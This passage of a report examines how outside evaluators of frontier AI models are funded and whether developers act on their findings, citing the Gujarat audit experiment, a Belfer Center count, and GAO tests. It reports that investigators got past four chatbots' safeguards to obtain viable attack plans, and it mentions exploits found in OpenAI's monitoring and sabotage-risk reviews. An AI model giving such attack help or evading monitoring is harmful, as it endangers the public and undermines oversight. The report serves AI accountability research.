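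Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, start the fund and provide the first money. The weak point is that companies would join voluntarily, so one angry about a report could leave and take its contribution with it. A compulsory levy would prevent this. American listed companies already pay a compulsory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But a levy needs legislation, and companies would lobby over the details.

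Public funding would avoid commercial ties, but a government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome a damning report. None of the six funding models gives an evaluator the right to access an unreleased AI model, so even the best evaluator would need the developer's permission or a law requiring access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment affects what auditors report comes from pollution control in India. The most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with 473 factories, run with the state's pollution regulator.

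They randomly placed 233 of the factories in a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Other technical staff went back to some of the factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these checks more closely earned more.

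Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors' readings tended to fall just below the limit, which suggests that many had chosen a number that would pass. Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Factories under the reformed system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others.

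This is strong evidence that the way an audit market works can corrupt audit results and that reform can improve them. But the experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A central fund that paid AI evaluators but never checked their work might achieve much less.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. A second technician can probe the same chimney to find out whether the first one lied. Nobody has an equally trusted measure of whether a model could automate AI research, and two honest teams may disagree because they used different harnesses. Evaluators could still repeat some of each other's tests on the same checkpoint, which would expose invented or careless results but not a shared mistake about what the test measures.

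Random assignment also works only if auditors are largely interchangeable. SecureBio could not take over Irregular's hacking tests, so a fund could choose at random only among evaluators with the right skills. For some subjects, there may be only one or two. A developer under a voluntary scheme could also reject an evaluator it did not like, whereas Gujarat's factories had to submit an audit, and the regulator could punish those that broke the limits.

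The scale of false reporting in Gujarat may not carry over to AI evaluation either. Gujarat's auditors were commercial firms doing routine work for low fees, and factories could easily replace them. METR takes no fee and has a reputation to protect. The experiment gives more reason to worry about a future market where dozens of firms compete for compulsory AI audits than about the few non-profits that test models now. Illinois will create a small market of that kind in 2028, when large developers will have to choose and pay an auditor every year.

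### What would settle the question

Developers and evaluators could run a similar experiment. For half of a series of model releases, the developer would choose the evaluator as it does now. For the other half, a central body would choose one at random from those qualified in the subject. Every evaluator would get the same fee, access and number of days, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests.

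Suppose 80% of evaluations were favourable when developers chose the evaluator, but only 50% when the central body did. The experiment would need about 40 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Five developers, each releasing a model every two months, would take between two and three years to provide these 80 evaluations. It would be quicker to give each model to two evaluators, one chosen in each way, and compare their reports. Planting a harmless fault in the material would also show which evaluator was more likely to find and report a problem.

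This experiment would test the effect of letting companies choose their evaluators, but not the effect of evaluators wanting future access, because even a randomly chosen evaluator might hope for more work from the company. To help measure that second effect, developers could publish a list of every outside evaluation they commission, with the evaluator, the payment, the days allowed and whether a report appeared. After a few years, researchers could check whether evaluators who published harsh findings received fewer invitations or less time than those who published mild ones. The list would have to include evaluations that ended without a report, since a company that wanted to hide a bad result would leave those out.

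## Whether outside findings change what developers do

A developer can give an evaluator deep access, let it publish a harsh report and then change nothing. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at AVERI, told NPR that evaluations can contribute to a cycle in which evaluators test a model, the developer fixes the problems, and more tests follow before the developer decides on release. To know whether this cycle took place, an outsider needs to see the finding, the fix and the second test. The public often sees the finding and sometimes hears of a fix, but published second tests seem to be rare.

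### The Belfer Center's count

Four Harvard researchers tried to measure how often developers respond to outside findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, draws on 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classed 211 of these as adverse, meaning that a test had found something about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They judged company responses to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk.

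A response counted only if it was specific, in proportion to the risk, and publicly documented by the company with explicit attribution. A change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access could qualify, but a general promise to improve could not. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

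The 86% is the share of significant findings with no documented response, and the share that developers ignored could be much lower. A developer may fix a fault quietly because describing it would help attackers, or announce the fix without crediting anyone. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have responded to 57% of the significant findings. Fixes are also hard to attribute when a system card omits the evaluator's name, as Brundage and colleagues noted. Developers had little time to act on findings from August 2026, and some academics may never have told the company what they found.

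Other gaps in the record could make developers look better than they are. A company may credit an outside test for a change it had already planned, and the sample can't include findings that a contract kept secret. Stephen Casper, the first author, also co-wrote the 2024 paper arguing for deeper access, so he has a position in this debate. But a developer that had made an adequate fix could have met the study's standard by naming the finding and the change in one sentence of a system card. Developers met that standard for only 25 of 179 serious findings, which is a poor record even if they made other fixes in private.

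### Fixes that only the developer has confirmed

The best evidence of a fix is a retest by the evaluator who found the fault. In the summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, the evaluators reported particular flaws, and OpenAI says it patched them, according to The Straits Times. The link between finding and fix is therefore unusually clear, but the evaluators had not done a retest when they published, so the patches remained unverified. They could check the patches fairly quickly by trying the same exploits again.

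The evidence that government testers prompt changes is weaker. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the American and British institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, with work on capability assessments and biological safeguards that "led to concrete improvements in our systems". OpenAI volunteered this credit, which is some evidence that the tests mattered. But the post does not describe the improvements, so readers cannot check them, and it was written to promote shared standards and a foundation that OpenAI helped to set up. The statement alone would probably not count as a response under the Belfer definition.

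More is known about the developers' replies to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026, GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they used two of the chatbots to plan an attack with explosives and the other two to plan one on the electricity grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They concluded the plans were largely viable.

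All four companies replied in writing. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Google said the GAO had tested earlier models, while Anthropic and SpaceXAI described protections they had added since the tests. OpenAI's reply is the most specific, but its replay had no outside verification. Replaying old requests also can't show how the model would respond to someone who rewords a request after each refusal. OpenAI may also have made the newer model more cautious before it knew about the GAO's results.

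The GAO did not say which chatbot had produced which answers, so readers can't match the companies' fixes to the faults. Two platforms removed parts of their chat histories, and the GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

The companies also disputed the findings. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. If a company has a reasonable objection to a finding, its failure to act on the finding doesn't prove negligence, but it should have to publish the objection.

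### Corrected documents and postponed releases

Some reviews lead a company to correct what it tells the public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold for automating AI research. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question and objected that the statement was inaccurate.

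METR then wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one of the report with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), drops one significant objection and one minor one. Publishing both was useful because readers can see which criticisms METR expected Anthropic to act on. However, the reviews are evidence only that METR expected corrections, since it had not yet seen the final text.

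METR's larger objections stayed in both versions. One was that the lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50%, which could mean anything from almost impossible to nearly even. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", surveying more people, and reporting measures that would reveal faster progress earlier. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did cite such measures. But during the spring review, Anthropic had already given METR some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration, so it may have intended to report them anyway.

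The evidence is slightly better for an earlier correction. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, then a revised version it received on 3 March, so it already had the revised text when it said it expected the public report to change. Such corrections matter to people who rely on the documents, but they don't make the model safer.

Postponing a release is a much bigger sacrifice for a developer than rewriting a paragraph. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei answered a critic of Anthropic's record with a list of the company's safety decisions, including delaying its Mythos model. The list doesn't attribute the delay to an outside evaluator, so it is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold a model back, but not that an outside finding can make it do so.

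### Anthropic's threshold in November

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

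METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published this, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, which gives a fuller order of events:

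- 26 October: the first prospectus warns that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened.
- 2 November: an amended version adds that Anthropic has missed one before, and says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- 5 November: METR publishes its review and its wider assessment of research speed.
- 9 November: the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 states that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
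- 10 November: a second amendment says that Anthropic has determined that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

METR's criticism may have caused the change, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it did. Three days before METR published, Anthropic had warned that it might soon meet the threshold. Both organisations were studying much of the same data and could have reached similar conclusions separately. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said on the day METR published that the company was planning its own report on where it stood against its policy. A company selling shares also has strong legal reasons to keep its prospectus up to date. And METR's criticism concerned acceleration up to July, whereas Anthropic's judgement relied on forecasts.

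The early warning doesn't rule out METR's influence, either. METR had been working with Anthropic's data and staff since August, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review before publication, so METR could have influenced the 2 November wording. Finding out whether it did would require Anthropic's dated drafts and a record of when its staff first heard each of METR's criticisms, and even then, several causes might have contributed.

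### What could make a finding binding

Evaluators can't order a developer to fix anything. A finding becomes binding only if ignoring it breaks a promise or a rule that somebody else can enforce.

| Route | How it could work | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer agrees to answer each recommendation by a deadline, or a customer won't buy until the developer fixes the fault | Known agreements with evaluators deal mainly with access, scope and publication |
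| Board | Directors receive the findings and order a fix | Promised in the White House accord, which nobody can enforce |
| Safety framework | A result crosses a threshold and triggers safeguards or a pause | In use, but often vague and open to revision by the company |
| Regulator | A public authority orders a fix, imposes a fine or recalls the model | The EU has these powers; American powers are narrower |
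| Insurer | The developer pays more, or gets no cover, until it fixes the fault | Mostly a proposal for frontier models |
| Public pressure | Customers, employees, journalists and politicians demand a change | In use, with unpredictable results |

Contracts can also include exit clauses, discussed by Charnock and colleagues, that let a developer keep adverse findings from the public and disclose only that a review took place. These clauses might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but they remove most of the pressure to act on the results.

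In principle, safety frameworks seem to be the most direct way for outside findings to change what developers do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and many frameworks didn't make clear who would make the final decision. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear reason. The scores cover only what companies had written, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

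Little may follow automatically from meeting Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting it. Zinner describes the policy's plans, which include recording critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing more ambitious security research. The third version of the policy gives senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over big advances in capability. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

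The law makes some frameworks harder to ignore. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer may also respond to such a law by promising less in its framework. The European Commission can act against a model regardless of what its developer promised, but it has had this power only since August 2026.

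Insurers and large customers could use the same findings to set terms. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a business buying a product built on a frontier model should learn how the model performs where the business will use it, without receiving the developer's trade secrets. A hospital could then refuse to renew a contract until the supplier fixed a fault. This could work well for products on sale, but it wouldn't apply to models that developers use only internally.

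Public pressure has the widest reach. After the GAO report, Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, said one of its first hearings in the new Congress would examine AI risks. A hearing can embarrass a company into acting or lead to a law, but it doesn't itself require anyone to change a model.

### Whether evaluation gives cover to a release

Some critics think outside evaluation makes matters worse by lending respectability to a release that the company has already decided on. The company chooses the launch date, gives evaluators a few days and names them in the system card, which readers may take as approval. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluators let companies carry on until someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, which puts the burden of proof on the public when companies should have to prove that their models are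 safe.

Apollo Research's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports part of the charge. Apollo said it had too little time for a formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model anyway, so the release can't have depended on Apollo's verdict. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) similarly criticises the limited access in OpenAI's November programme, and objects to OpenAI calling the assessments "collaborations". The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's description of the limits matches the published terms.

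Current tests can't prove that a frontier model is safe, so a strict requirement for proof would stop frontier releases. People who think the danger is great enough may accept that. Others will need a rule for deciding whether to release a model when the evidence is poor. At present, the developer usually makes that decision alone.

The reply to the critics is that disclosure has value even when reviewers have no veto. McCandlish argued that more access makes reviewers better able to draw attention to problems. METR couldn't make Anthropic slow down, but the public knows from its review that "not yet by a factor of 2" could mean 1.97. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's own risk report also contained a lot of new information that the company did not have to disclose, some of it "rather alarming". Politicians and investors can use such facts even if the company does nothing.

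An outside evaluation can inform people beyond the developer only if the evaluator can publish it. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's spring review but didn't use it. By November Anthropic could only redact, but it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Disclosure also helps most when outsiders can act on the findings. A school can stop using a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it can't fix a flaw in how a developer monitors its own research agents.

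A developer could answer much of the charge by writing down, before a test begins, which results would delay the launch. The evaluator would keep a dated copy and publish it with the findings. If no possible result would have delayed the launch, readers would know that the test had no part in the decision.

### Records that would show whether findings matter

Developers and evaluators already have most of the facts needed to measure the effect of outside findings. Charnock and colleagues favour publishing recommendations together with developers' responses, as OpenAI did after the outside review of its gpt-oss experiment. A public log could make this routine. Each entry would need:

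- the finding, its severity, and the date the developer received it
- the evaluator's recommendation
- the developer's response, including its reasons if it disputes the finding or declines to act
- the fix, and the date it took effect
- the result of a retest, and who carried it out
- any effect on a release or on internal use of the model

The log should include findings that got no response and reviews that ended without a report, or it would mainly record successes. If details would help an attacker, the entry could omit the method but still give the severity, the dates and whether a retest succeeded. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up could make developers' responses more consistent.

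A log would raise the share of findings with a documented response even if developers fixed no more faults, so researchers should count the fixes that pass a retest. They would also need to know which faults the developer had already found. Before each review, the developer could give a trusted third party a sealed, dated list of known faults and planned fixes, to be opened after the evaluators reported. If a serious fault was missing from the list and the developer fixed it within weeks of hearing about it, the outside finding very probably prompted the fix. For faults already on the list, researchers could check whether the developer fixed them sooner when evaluators also reported them.
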